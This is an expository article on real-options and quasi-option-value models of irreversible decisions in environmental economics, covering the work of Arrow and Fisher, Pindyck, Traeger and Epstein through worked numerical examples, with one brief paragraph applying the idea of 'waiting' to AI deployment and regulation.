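# Real-options models in which both acting and waiting are irreversible, from environmental policy to AI

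## Irreversible choices, learning and the value of waiting

Real-options models are economic models of decisions that somebody can delay but cannot fully undo once made. The name comes from finance, where a call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price before a set date. The right is worth money because the holder can watch the share price before deciding. A "real" option is the same kind of right over something other than a security, such as a building plot, a forest or a public policy. Economists use the models to work out what the right is worth and when to use it up.

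In environmental policy, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to make coal-burning power stations fit scrubbers, which remove sulphur from their smoke. Nobody yet knows how much the sulphur harms the lakes downwind, but ten more years of measurement would narrow the range considerably. If the regulator orders the scrubbers now and the harm proves slight, the companies cannot get their money back. If the regulator waits and the harm proves grave, some of the lakes may be impossible to restore. Advice to keep options open therefore doesn't help the regulator until someone works out which options each choice closes.

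### Net present value and the now-or-never comparison

The standard tool for such decisions is net present value (NPV), which is the expected benefits of a policy minus its expected costs, both discounted to today because a dollar that arrives later is worth less. A policy is worth adopting if its NPV is positive, and among several policies the one with the highest NPV is preferred. Discounting has a large effect over long periods. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, the MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2006) gives the example of a $100 benefit fifty years away, which is worth about $37 today at a discount rate of 2 per cent and about $14 at 4 per cent.

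The net present value (NPV) rule, as usually taught, treats every choice as now or never. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) used a small example to show how the rule can fail when a firm can wait. The firm can spend $800 on a factory that will produce one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the expected income is worth $1,100, so building now has an NPV of $300 and the firm should build under the rule. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it gives up the first year's sales and has a 50 per cent chance of never building, yet this plan is worth $386 today. The extra $86 is the value of being able to decide next year. It comes from the bad case, when waiting saves the firm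 from paying $800 for a factory worth $550.

A firm that had to build today or never should build, since a gain of $300 is better than nothing. In Pindyck's example, even a firm that can wait should build at once if the factory costs less than $642, because the lost year of sales then outweighs the chance to avoid a mistake. Ben Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the general rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

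The NPV method still works here, since the $386 is itself the NPV of a plan to wait and then decide whether to build. The figure is based on plain expected values, so waiting is better even if the firm is not averse to risk. The mistake is to compare "build now" only with "never build" and leave out the plan to wait.

### What waiting needs in order to pay

Waiting has this kind of premium only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is irreversible, and the decision-maker may learn more before the later date. Removing each condition in turn from the widget example shows why all three are needed. If the price is certain to stay at $100, building now is worth $300 and building next year only about $273, so the firm has no reason to wait. If the price is uncertain but the firm must still decide next year without knowing it, waiting is again worth about $273, because the expected price is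 unchanged. If the firm learns the price in time but can also sell the factory back for the full $800 when the price drops, building now is worth about $414 and waiting about $386, because building now lets the firm collect the first year's sales and still escape the bad outcome.

The news must also be able to change the decision. If the price could move only to $110 or $90, the firm would build either way and would gain nothing by waiting a year.

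In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Anthony Fisher (1997) explains that the right to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting depend on each other for their value, because the decision maker must both learn something and still be free to act on it. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* draws the lesson for governments that ignorance is no reason to delay if waiting will not resolve it. Delay can be worthwhile for other reasons, such as when the price of equipment is falling on a known schedule, but an analyst can identify that gain by comparing acting now with acting later, without using options theory.

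The classic case is a land-use decision in which a government must choose whether to let a developer turn a wilderness into a ski resort. Few people visit the wilderness now, and nobody knows how many will care about it in thirty years. If few do, the developer can still build then. But if the resort is built now and people later come to prize the wilderness, it cannot be restored. Pindyck points out that this problem depends on uncertainty, because if the government knew today how society would value both uses in each of the next 200 years, it could compare the two totals and never regret its choice.

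Pindyck adds that protecting the wilderness is irreversible too, because the wages and holidays the resort would have provided are lost for good. That is true, but a lost ski season does not restrict a later government in the same way as a lost wilderness, and calling both "irreversible" can easily mislead.

### Irreversible choices and irrecoverable losses

An irreversible choice removes some option that would otherwise have been open later, or makes it costly. An irrecoverable loss is a loss that nobody can make good later, and it need not change which options remain. The lost ski season is an irrecoverable loss. The income never comes back, yet next year the government has the same two courses before it as this year. Building the resort is an irreversible choice, since afterwards only one course is left. (A law that forbade building for ever, and that no later government could repeal,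 would be an irreversible choice too.)

Without this distinction, the idea is open to the objection that every loss is irreversible. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that this is true in one sense, because time runs in one direction. If a project to drill for oil in Alaska starts five years late, people lose the oil they would have had in those years, but the oil is still in the ground and the option to drill is intact.

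Fisher met the same objection in the 1970s, when he and John Krutilla first argued that economics should account for irreversibility. Fisher (2000) recalls in *Reflections on Irreversibility* that some economists replied that everything is irreversible, and others that nothing is, since enough money and technique can restore any landscape or people will find a substitute for it. Fisher and Krutilla answered with the example of a dam. Removing it does not bring back the valley. The soaked banks may slide into the reservoir as the water drops, and the built-up sediment leaves different ground from what the river ran over. Some people also value a natural place for its authenticity, as others value an original painting, and restoration cannot recreate that.

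Irrecoverable losses can be far more serious than irreversible choices. Sunstein gives the example of air pollution that would kill 200 people a year. Those deaths are permanent, but a regulator who waits a year can still impose the same rule, with the same effect on later deaths. The deaths therefore count in full as a loss from waiting, and adding a premium for "irreversibility" would count them twice. Other irreversible losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, hardly matter.

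Sunstein also distinguishes another meaning of "irreversible". When people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that the species was unique and different in kind from any sum of money. This is an ethical claim that option value does not capture.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. A felled primary forest may grow back as a secondary forest that looks similar but has a different ecology. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that made substantial use of the terms and found that 74.7 per cent did not define them. Some uses of "irreversible" were categorical, as with extinction. Others were relative to a human timescale, so a change could count as irreversible even if nature would undo it in ten thousand years. The relative sense is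 usually enough for a policy decision, since an option that returns in ten thousand years is effectively lost.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

In the scrubber case, both acting and waiting have irreversible consequences. The money for the equipment is a sunk cost, which nobody can recover if the regulator later reverses the decision. Acting now instead of later also avoids lasting damage, which Pindyck calls a sunk benefit. An ordinary NPV calculation overstates the value of immediate action if it leaves out how the sunk cost limits later choices, and understates it if it leaves out the sunk benefit.

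Pindyck explains why the two irreversibilities have opposite effects on policy by asking which kind of news would bring regret. Suppose a pollutant stays in the air for decades, but firms can cut it without buying long-lived equipment. If the harm proves smaller than expected, the regulator can relax the limit and little is lost. If the harm proves larger, even a drastic limit will take many years to bring the concentration down. Only bad news would bring regret, which is a reason to set a stricter limit today. Now suppose the pollutant clears quickly but the equipment lasts for decades. The regulator can respond to bad news by tightening the limit, but good news leaves firms with equipment they did not need, which is a reason to set a laxer one.

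A pollutant's durability also determines whether emitting it limits later choices. Smoke that disperses within a week may do irrecoverable harm in that week, but it leaves next year's regulator with the same options as this year's. A gas that accumulates removes the option of a lower concentration later. Greenhouse gases accumulate, and much of the equipment for avoiding them is long-lived, so in climate policy both emitting and investing in abatement limit later choices.

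### What "waiting" refers to

Waiting means different things in different policy problems. In the wilderness case, the government leaves the trees standing and so postpones the irreversible act. In pollution policy, waiting postpones one irreversible act, the purchase of equipment, but allows another to continue every day as factories keep emitting. This is why the OECD handbook warns that an analysis of delay in climate policy has to include the extra warming that builds up during the delay.

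Both sides of a dispute can therefore argue in terms of options. Sunstein reports that the American judge Richard Posner described modest emissions cuts now as buying an option to slow global warming more cheaply later. Opponents of early cuts apply the same reasoning to money, which they would keep uncommitted until they know more. Sunstein objects that Posner left out the irreversible losses from the cuts themselves, but he too concludes that the risks of climate change are large enough to justify greater investment in cutting emissions.

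Even a court order to leave things as they are may do permanent harm. For some years, American appeals courts presumed that environmental damage was irreparable, so they tended to halt a disputed project while the case went on. They made an exception when halting the project would itself damage the environment. Sunstein gives the example of a logging road. If a court blocks the road, foresters cannot remove diseased trees, and the infection may spread through the national forests.

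The ambiguity is worse with artificial intelligence, because "waiting" may mean that a company or government does not deploy a system until it knows more, or that a government does not regulate systems that others are already deploying. These policies are nearly opposite, yet people defend both as the cautious choice. Any argument from the value of waiting therefore depends on which act is irreversible, and on whether it happens when the decision is made or throughout the delay.

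### How the theory developed

The theory began with work on environmental preservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. They showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity even when the decision maker is risk-neutral, and called the gain from holding back "quasi-option value". Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same case and named the "irreversibility effect". Twenty years later, Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, built a general theory of business investment on the analogy with financial options. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two approaches were formally equivalent, while Traeger (2014) distinguished more precisely between the quantities they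 measure. In the simplest versions of both, only one of the two choices, acting or waiting, is irreversible. Fisher credits Charles Kolstad with the first joint analysis of the two irreversibilities, in a 1996 model that included both long-lived abatement equipment and a long-lived pollutant. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, then combined the sunk costs of a policy and irreversible environmental damage in a single model of when to adopt it.

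## How expected learning gives postponement a value

In Arrow and Fisher's 1974 model, the only irreversible choice is to develop a piece of land. This makes it easier to see where the value of postponement comes from than in models where waiting is also irreversible.

### The decision tree

The model has two periods. In period one, a planner either develops the land or preserves it. Development is permanent, but if she preserves the land, she chooses again in period two. She knows what development is worth in both periods, but she doesn't know whether the value of preservation in period two will be high or low. Development is worth less than the high value and more than the low one, so the right choice in period two depends on which occurs.

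Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, presents the problem as a tree. Let D₁ and D₂ be the benefits of development in periods one and two, H and L the high and low benefits of preservation in period two, and q the probability of H. Preservation yields no benefit in period one, and H > D₂ > L.

Suppose that nobody will learn anything before period two. Developing at once is worth D₁ + D₂, and preserving in both periods is worth qH + (1 − q)L on average. Preserving now and developing later is worth only D₂, which is always less than developing at once. The planner should therefore develop at once if

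D₁ + D₂ > qH + (1 − q)L.

Now suppose that she will find out before period two which value is the true one. If it is H, she goes on preserving. If it is L, she develops and gets D₂ instead. Preserving in period one is then worth qH + (1 − q)D₂, and she should develop at once only if

D₁ + D₂ > qH + (1 − q)D₂.

The only change is that D₂ replaces L on the right-hand side, which makes the condition harder to meet because D₂ is larger. Subtracting D₂ from both sides gives D₁ > q(H − D₂). The left side is the income from developing one period early, and the right side is the expected loss from having developed land that would have been worth more preserved. L drops out because a planner who learns that preservation has a low value will develop the land however low that value is.

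Suppose D₁ = 20, D₂ = 60, H = 120 and L = 20, with H and L equally likely. Developing at once is worth 80 and preserving for good is worth 70, so a planner who expects to learn nothing develops. A planner with the same land and odds who expects to learn the value of preservation before period two waits, because she can then preserve the land if the value is H and develop it if the value is L. For her, preserving in period one is worth 90 (half of 120 plus half of 60).

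In this model, the prospect of learning can turn a decision to develop into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Henry reached the same result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will choose the irreversible option too often. Both results assume that the choice is all-or-nothing and that information arrives whether or not anyone develops, and they can fail otherwise.

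### Quasi-option value

The difference between the two rules is the quasi-option value (QOV). Fisher and Hanemann (1989) define it in *Option Value* as the value of preserving in period one when the planner will learn, minus that value when she will not. Developing at once is worth the same in both situations, since it leaves no later choice that the information could improve. In the example the QOV is 90 − 70 = 20.

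The quasi-option value (QOV) cannot be negative, because a planner who receives news is free to ignore it. By Jensen's inequality, the average payoff from choosing the best action after the news arrives is at least as large as the best average payoff from an action chosen beforehand.

The QOV depends on how much the planner gains when the news changes her plan. If she would otherwise have preserved for good, she gains D₂ − L whenever the value proves low. If she would otherwise have developed in period two, she gains H − D₂ whenever it proves high. The QOV is therefore the smaller of (1 − q)(D₂ − L) and q(H − D₂). It is zero when the planner is already certain, and for given benefits it is largest when, without news, she would be indifferent between developing and preserving in period two.

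Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the QOV as a shadow tax, a notional charge that corrects the decision of a planner who overlooks learning. In the example, a charge of 20 lowers the value of immediate development from 80 to 60. That is less than the 70 the planner assigns to preservation, so even this planner preserves the land.

In 1989 Fisher and Hanemann estimated a quasi-option value (QOV) for a real plant, using partly hypothetical figures. A search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, had found a perennial form of teosinte, the closest wild relative of corn, which breeders might use to develop a cheaper crop. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development, and the QOV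 was $0.328 billion. Because development had a much higher expected benefit in period two, a planner who expected to learn nothing would develop at once for any gain in period one. Expecting to learn would raise the required gain to more than $0.328 billion.

Developing at once can be the better choice even when the QOV is positive. If D₁ in the land example is 40 instead of 20, developing at once is worth 100 and waiting is worth 90, so the planner should develop, though the QOV is still 20. The economist A. M. Freeman argued in 1984 that the QOV might be negative. Fisher and Hanemann attributed this to confusing the QOV with the whole net benefit of waiting, which is −10 in this example. They added that Arrow and Fisher had claimed only that irreversibility lowers an act's net benefits, not that every irreversible act is wrong.

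### Acting later without learning

A planner who starts from the ordinary now-or-never NPV has left out two things: that she might learn, and that she could act later even if she learned nothing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the latter a name of its own, the simple option value (SOV). The definitions are easiest to follow as differences between four totals:

- V(now) is the value of acting today.
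- V(never) is the value of not acting today or later.
- V(later) is the value of not acting today but being free to act next period, with no new information.
- V(learn) is the value of not acting today and choosing next period after learning the truth.

Then

NPV = V(now) − V(never)

SOV = V(later) − V(never)

QOV = V(learn) − V(later).

The planner should act today only if V(now) > V(learn). Subtracting V(never) from both sides gives Traeger's exact rule, which is to act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV.

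The Dixit-Pindyck option value is a different quantity. It is the gain from being able to choose now or later, with learning, over having to choose now or never:

Dixit-Pindyck value = the larger of V(now) and V(learn), minus the larger of V(now) and V(never).

If this is positive, the planner should wait. If it is zero, she can apply the ordinary NPV rule and act today if the NPV is positive.

### Two worked examples

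In Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and has an equal chance of paying off well or not at all. If the planner postpones it for a period, she multiplies both the cost and the payoff by a discount factor β < 1.

In the first example, the high payoff is 2. The expected payoff is 1, equal to the cost, so the NPV is 0. Postponing the project without learning also gains nothing, so the SOV is 0. If the planner learns the payoff before she pays, she goes ahead only when it is high, which happens half the time and gives her a profit of 1, discounted by β. The QOV is therefore β/2, and waiting is better for any β above zero.

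In the second example the high payoff is 4, so the expected payoff is 2 and the NPV is 1. The SOV is β, the value of the same project one period later. The QOV is again β/2, because the news changes the decision only in the bad case, where it saves the planner a cost of 1. Waiting is better if β + β/2 > 1, or β > 2/3. If β is smaller, the loss from delay exceeds the value of the information.

A period in this model is as long as it takes to learn the answer, so a discount factor of 2/3 is less extreme than it looks. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year, β falls to 2/3 after a little more than ten years. The planner should therefore wait for a study that will take five years but not for one that will take fifteen. Better prospects shorten the longest worthwhile wait. If the high payoff were 10, β would have to exceed 8/9, which at 4 per cent limits the wait to about three years.

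The table sets these cases beside the land example and Pindyck's widget factory.

| Case | NPV | SOV | QOV | Dixit-Pindyck value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land, D₁ = 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | Wait |
| Land, D₁ = 40 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Develop now |
| High payoff 2, β = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Wait |
| High payoff 4, β = 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Wait |
| High payoff 4, β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Act now |
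| Widget factory | 300 | 273 | 114 | 86 | Wait |

Separating the SOV from the QOV also helps when the planner may not learn the truth in time. If she has a probability r of learning it in time, and otherwise learns nothing, then not acting today is worth SOV + r × QOV more than never acting. Waiting is better if r is greater than (NPV − SOV)/QOV. This threshold is about 24 per cent for the widget factory, so even an unreliable forecast of next year's price would justify a delay. For the land with D₁ = 20 it is 50 per cent, a difference that the Dixit-Pindyck value alone would not show.

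### Option value and the value of information

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) showed that the QOV differs from the value of information in the usual sense. The usual value is the planner's best result with the information minus her best result without it, and she can choose a different action in period one in each case. The QOV is a conditional value of information, because it measures what the information is worth to a planner who will preserve the land in period one whatever happens.

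The land example shows how much the QOV and the value of information can differ. With D₁ = 20, the planner's best result is 90 if she will learn and 80 if she will not, since without news she would develop at once. The information is worth 10 to her, while the QOV is 20. With D₁ = 40, she develops at once either way, so the information is worth nothing, but the QOV is still 20. The two are equal only if she would preserve the land even without news, as she would with D₁ = 5. When she must develop all of the land or none of it, the QOV is never smaller than the value of information. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when the planner can develop part of the land.

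The distinction matters most when somebody has to pay for the research. Fisher and Hanemann note that a study is not worth commissioning if it costs more than the expected value of its information. Suppose that D₁ = 20, a survey of the land costs 15, and nothing can be learned without it. A planner willing to spend up to the QOV of 20 would commission the survey and end up with 90 − 15 = 75 on average, less than the 80 she would get by developing at once.

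### Are the environmental and financial values the same?

Fisher argued that the Dixit-Pindyck option value and quasi-option value (QOV) were equivalent, partly so that environmental economists could use results from the much larger literature on investment and financial options. In a 1997 working paper, published in 2000, he expressed the Dixit-Pindyck value as the value of the better choice between acting now and waiting with learning, minus the value of the better choice between acting now and waiting without learning. Because acting now had the same value in both terms, he cancelled it, which left the QOV.

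The cancellation works only if acting now is not the better choice in either comparison. In the land example with D₁ = 20, the larger of 80 and 90 minus the larger of 80 and 70 is 90 − 80 = 10. Cancelling the 80s first gives 90 − 70 = 20, which is the QOV but not the actual difference.

In *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* (working paper 2003, journal article 2005), Mensink and Requate pointed out the flaws in Fisher's proof. They divided the Dixit-Pindyck value into the QOV and a "pure postponement value", which is what the planner gains or loses by delaying if she learns nothing in the meantime. In the example, the pure postponement value is 70 − 80 = −10 and the QOV is 20, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 10. Fisher published a one-page reply in which, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance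 Framework* (2015), he conceded that the concepts are equal only in special cases.

Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, argue that the two sides had different planners in mind. Fisher's planner would preserve the land in period one even with no prospect of learning, as is natural in a debate about conservation. Mensink and Requate were thinking of a firm that would invest at once if it expected to learn nothing. For Fisher's planner, the two option values are equal, as he claimed, provided that both calculations assign the same value to not investing.

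Traeger's general formula covers both planners and can be reduced to three cases:

- If the NPV is zero or negative, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals QOV + SOV.
- If the NPV is positive but waiting is better, it equals QOV + SOV − NPV.
- If acting now is better, it is zero.

The two values are therefore equal when the project is not worth doing today and would not be worth doing later without news, as in Traeger's first example. They are also equal if the SOV happens to equal the NPV. They generally differ when the project looks profitable today, which is also when the value of waiting can change a decision.

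The 2015 paper concludes that analysts should drop the QOV. In financial terms, the Dixit-Pindyck value is the ordinary "time value" of an option, its price minus what the holder would get by using it immediately. The QOV corresponds to a much rarer contract, whose value is the smaller of an option to buy and an option to sell. It also omits the income the planner gives up by waiting. In the land example, the QOV stays at 20 when D₁ doubles. Traeger is more favourable to the QOV. The Dixit-Pindyck value gives the simpler rule, but the QOV and SOV together show how much of the case for waiting comes from learning, which an analyst needs to know if the learning is in doubt.

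The same paper also argues that Hanemann was wrong to treat the value of information as a lower limit for the QOV. It equates the value of information with the Dixit-Pindyck value, which can exceed the QOV when a project that is unprofitable today is likely to become profitable later. This objection fails because the Dixit-Pindyck value measures the gain over a now-or-never choice, while the uninformed planner in Hanemann's comparison can still act later.

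### Mistakes that follow from confusing them

Comparing the NPV with the QOV alone is a common mistake. The 2015 paper uses the widget factory with all prices and costs doubled, so that the NPV is 600 and the QOV is 227. An analyst who compared only these two numbers would build at once. But building a year later is worth 545 even without news, and adding this SOV brings the value of waiting to about 773, which exceeds the NPV. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* concludes that the QOV alone is a poor guide exactly when a decision is difficult.

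Any positive Dixit-Pindyck value means that the firm should wait, however large the NPV. For the original factory, the NPV is $300 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is $86, which is the amount by which waiting beats building. The opposite mistake is to treat the $86 as a cost and subtract it from the NPV, which leaves $214 and wrongly suggests that the firm should build.

Official guidance can add to the confusion. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, begins by separating the two concepts but ends by treating them as the same. It defines the QOV as the value of waiting minus the larger of the values of developing now and preserving for good, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value whenever waiting is best. An analyst who put this "QOV" into Traeger's rule would get the wrong answer. In the land example with D₁ = 20, it would be 10, the same as the NPV, so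 developing now and waiting would seem equally good, although waiting is worth 10 more.

The OECD chapter rejects listing the QOV among a forest's benefits, beside timber, tourism and clean water, as analysts sometimes do. It quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who describe the QOV as a benefit of better decision-making, not as something people value in the forest itself. Fisher and Hanemann had agreed with Freeman on this point in 1985. An analyst who has worked through the whole tree, including the plan to wait and then decide, has already counted the gain from learning, so adding a QOV to the value of waiting would count it twice.

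## When expected learning does not favour restraint

In Arrow and Fisher's model, the prospect of learning never favours development. This irreversibility effect is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions, though people often cite it as if it applied to every irreversible choice. When today's choice also changes the value of later choices, the prospect of better information can lead a planner to commit more today.

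### More and less informative news

The planner in Arrow and Fisher's model learns either everything or nothing. Most research falls somewhere in between, so a general result needs a way to compare sources of information. The statistician David Blackwell defined one source as more informative than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well with it, whatever their aims and options. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) gives an equivalent condition, that someone could reproduce the poorer source by adding noise to the better one. For example, a survey of a thousand visitors to a forest is more informative than the answers of a hundred of them. Blackwell's criterion can't rank that survey against a study of the forest's plants, because each would help with different decisions.

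Better information can move the planner's beliefs further. Suppose she now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that preservation has a high value. A less accurate survey might move her to 40 or 60 per cent, and a more accurate one to 10 or 90. Her average belief stays at 50 per cent either way, because she cannot expect today that the survey will raise or lower it. Planners awaiting the two surveys therefore face the same risk, and differ only in how much they will know when they choose again.

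### Epstein's condition

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, used Blackwell's definition to work out when better information reduces today's commitment. Let x be the amount that the planner commits today, and let p be the probabilities she will hold after the news. J(x, p) is the highest expected payoff she can then get from her later choices, and Jₓ(x, p) is the change in that payoff if she commits one more unit today. Assuming that the returns to commitment diminish, so that one level of x is best, Epstein proved that:

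- if Jₓ is concave in p, better information lowers x or leaves it unchanged;
- if Jₓ is convex in p, better information raises x or leaves it unchanged;
- if Jₓ is neither, the direction depends on the particular news.

The graph of a concave function bends downwards, so its average value at two points is lower than its value midway between them. Better information spreads out p, which lowers the average of a concave Jₓ. An extra unit of commitment is then worth less on average, so the planner commits less.

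Epstein's condition for expected learning to favour restraint requires that each extra unit of commitment make information less valuable to the planner. This does not follow from the fact that information never lowers her total payoff. Commitment can reduce the value of information by removing options, but it can also make the remaining options more valuable or more sensitive to news, in which case the condition may fail.

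### Two cases in which the effect holds

The irreversibility effect holds when the planner must develop all of the land or none of it, and has nothing left to decide once she develops. As in Arrow and Fisher's model, better information can then raise the value of preserving the land but not the value of developing it. This is true regardless of how today's choice affects later payoffs.

In Epstein's other safe case, which allows intermediate amounts, a planner decides how many acres of farmland to pave for highways. She can pave more later but cannot turn highway back into farmland. Today's payoff depends on the acres paved today, and the later payoff depends on the total paved by then, no matter when she paved them. Each extra acre of highway is worth less than the one before.

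To see why learning reduces paving here, consider the last acre she paves today. If the news makes her want more highway, she would have paved that acre later anyway, so paving it early makes no difference to the later payoff. If the news makes her want less highway, she cannot undo the acre and bears the expected loss on it. Writing v′ for the later value of that acre as highway instead of farmland,

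Jₓ = the smaller of 0 and the expected value of v′.

The expected value of v′ is a probability-weighted sum, so its graph against p is a straight line. The smaller of zero and a straight line has a graph with a single downward bend, so it is concave. By Epstein's theorem, better information therefore reduces paving.

Suppose that paving the last acre will be worth 4 if traffic grows and −6 if it does not, with equal odds. A planner who expects no news expects to lose 1 by paving it today. A planner who will learn whether traffic grows can still get the gain of 4 by paving later, so paving today gains her nothing if traffic grows and loses 6 if it does not, an expected loss of 3. The difference of 2 per acre is the shadow tax on paving, as Graham-Tomasi defines it in the 1993 paper.

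News has this effect only if it could determine whether the planner wants more highway or less. If every possible report would leave her wanting more, or every report would leave her wanting less, Jₓ is a straight line over the relevant beliefs and expected learning does not change today's decision.

Even a small gain from learning can change the best use of a large area. Mäler and Fisher's 2006 chapter in the *Handbook of Environmental Economics*, an early version of which was Mäler's 2002 paper, describes a 1996 study by Albers, Fisher and Hanemann of four plots in and beside Khao Yai National Park in Thailand. In each of three twelve-year periods, a planner could preserve a plot, allow uses such as small-scale farming, or develop it permanently. The option value was only 1.6 per cent of the land's total value. Yet a planner who ignored learning would develop one plot that a planner who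 expected to learn would preserve, leaving half as much parkland.

### When today's choice changes later payoffs

Adding one option to the land example from the previous section is enough to make the effect fail. As before, preservation will be worth 120 or 20 with equal odds, and later development is worth 60. Suppose developing one period early earns only 5, but the planner can instead cut an access track today, paid for by timber sales. The track permanently scars the land, which lowers the value of preservation by 2 in either case, but it also makes later development cheaper, raising its value from 60 to 68.

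| Choice today | Value with no news | Value with full news | Gain from the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the land untouched | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Cut the track | 68 | 93 | 25 |
| Develop at once | 65 | 65 | 0 |

A planner who expects to learn the value of preservation cuts a track across the land, even though the track is permanent. If preservation proves to have a low value, she will develop the land, and the track will make development more profitable. If she expected to learn nothing, she would leave the land untouched.

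Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give a general way to check such cases. They developed it for pollution problems where failing to act is the irreversible choice. The analyst calculates how much the information is worth after each possible choice today, then takes the difference. Here the information is worth 5 more after cutting the track, which outweighs the 2 by which cutting would be worse if no information were coming.

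Whether expected learning favours restraint also depends on the planner's starting beliefs. If the chance of a high preservation value were 40 per cent instead of 50, the advantage of cutting the track over leaving the land untouched would be 8 without news and 4 with full news. Learning would then count against the track, but not by enough to change the decision. In climate policy, today's emissions add directly to later damage, and models by Kolstad and by Ulph and Ulph include cases where expected learning does not favour restraint.

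### Attitudes to risk and the precautionary principle

Information can also increase commitment by making the future less worrying. Suppose a town has 100 units of groundwater that rain will not replace. Today each unit of water grows one unit of food. Later the town will use the remaining water to grow one of two crops. One will yield as much food per unit of water as today's crop and the other only a seventh as much, but nobody yet knows which is which.

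How much water the town should use today depends on its relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast an extra unit of food loses value as people have more. At a relative risk aversion of 2, one per cent more food lowers the value of an extra unit by about 2 per cent. In that case, the town should use 33 units today if it will have to guess which crop to plant, and 50 if it will know. The prospect of learning raises water use today, even though the water can't be recovered. A town that will know which crop to plant has less need to save water against a failed harvest.

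With a relative risk aversion of one half, the town should use 68 units of water now if it will have to guess the right crop later, and 50 if it will know. Knowing the right crop raises the return on saved water, and at this level of risk aversion that effect outweighs the reduced need to save. The two effects cancel when relative risk aversion is exactly 1. Epstein found the same threshold for a saver who will learn about the return on an investment.

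Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether reasoning of this kind supports the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration's version, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In the model, a society consumes a good that may prove toxic. Part of what it consumes today remains harmful later, and the damage is proportional to the amount that has built up. Research narrows the range of possible damage before the society next decides how much to consume. Gollier and his co-authors ask whether this society should consume less today than one that faces the same risk but expects no research.

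Expected learning has two opposing effects on how much the society consumes now. Better knowledge will let it choose its later consumption more efficiently, so it can expect to be better off and has less reason to hold back. But its later consumption will also depend on what the research finds. This makes the future more variable as seen from today, and a cautious society prepares for that by consuming less now.

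The strength of the first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, where v is the utility of later consumption. It measures how fast the value of an extra unit falls. The strength of the second depends on absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, which measures how strongly people save in response to a future risk. For risks that are small or have only two possible outcomes, Gollier and colleagues proved that better science justifies lower consumption today if and only if

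P ≥ 2A.

When relative risk aversion is a constant γ, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c at consumption c, so the condition reduces to γ ≤ 1. This is quite restrictive. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates of γ from 0.1 to 100, and note that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of about 30. For utility functions outside a standard family, no condition on attitudes to risk is enough for every kind of risk.

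This all applies even if the society could later remove the toxic stock at will. Gollier and colleagues then added an irreversibility constraint, under which the stock can fall no faster than it decays naturally. When P ≥ 2A, this strengthens the case for restraint. In a simulation with γ at 0.5, going from no information to the most informative research lowered today's consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 1, information lowered consumption only when the constraint could bind. With γ at 2, information raised consumption without the constraint, but could raise or lower it with the constraint. Irreversibility therefore favours restraint in this model, but other effects of learning can outweigh it. Gollier and Treich conclude in a book chapter on precaution that, for this reason, the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak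 economic basis".

### Restoration at a cost

If the highway planner can turn an acre back into farmland at a cost of k, she will never lose more than k on that acre, because she would restore it rather than accept a larger loss. When k is 5, she expects to lose 2.50 on the last acre if she will learn the truth and 1 if she won't, so learning reduces paving. When k is 1.50, her expected loss with learning falls to 0.75, so learning increases paving. When k is 2, the two expected losses are equal and learning doesn't change how much she paves.

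Without news, a planner would not pay 1.50 to restore paved land, because the expected loss from leaving it paved is only 1. A planner with news pays only on learning that the loss would otherwise be 6. The option to restore land can therefore make information more valuable after paving than before it.

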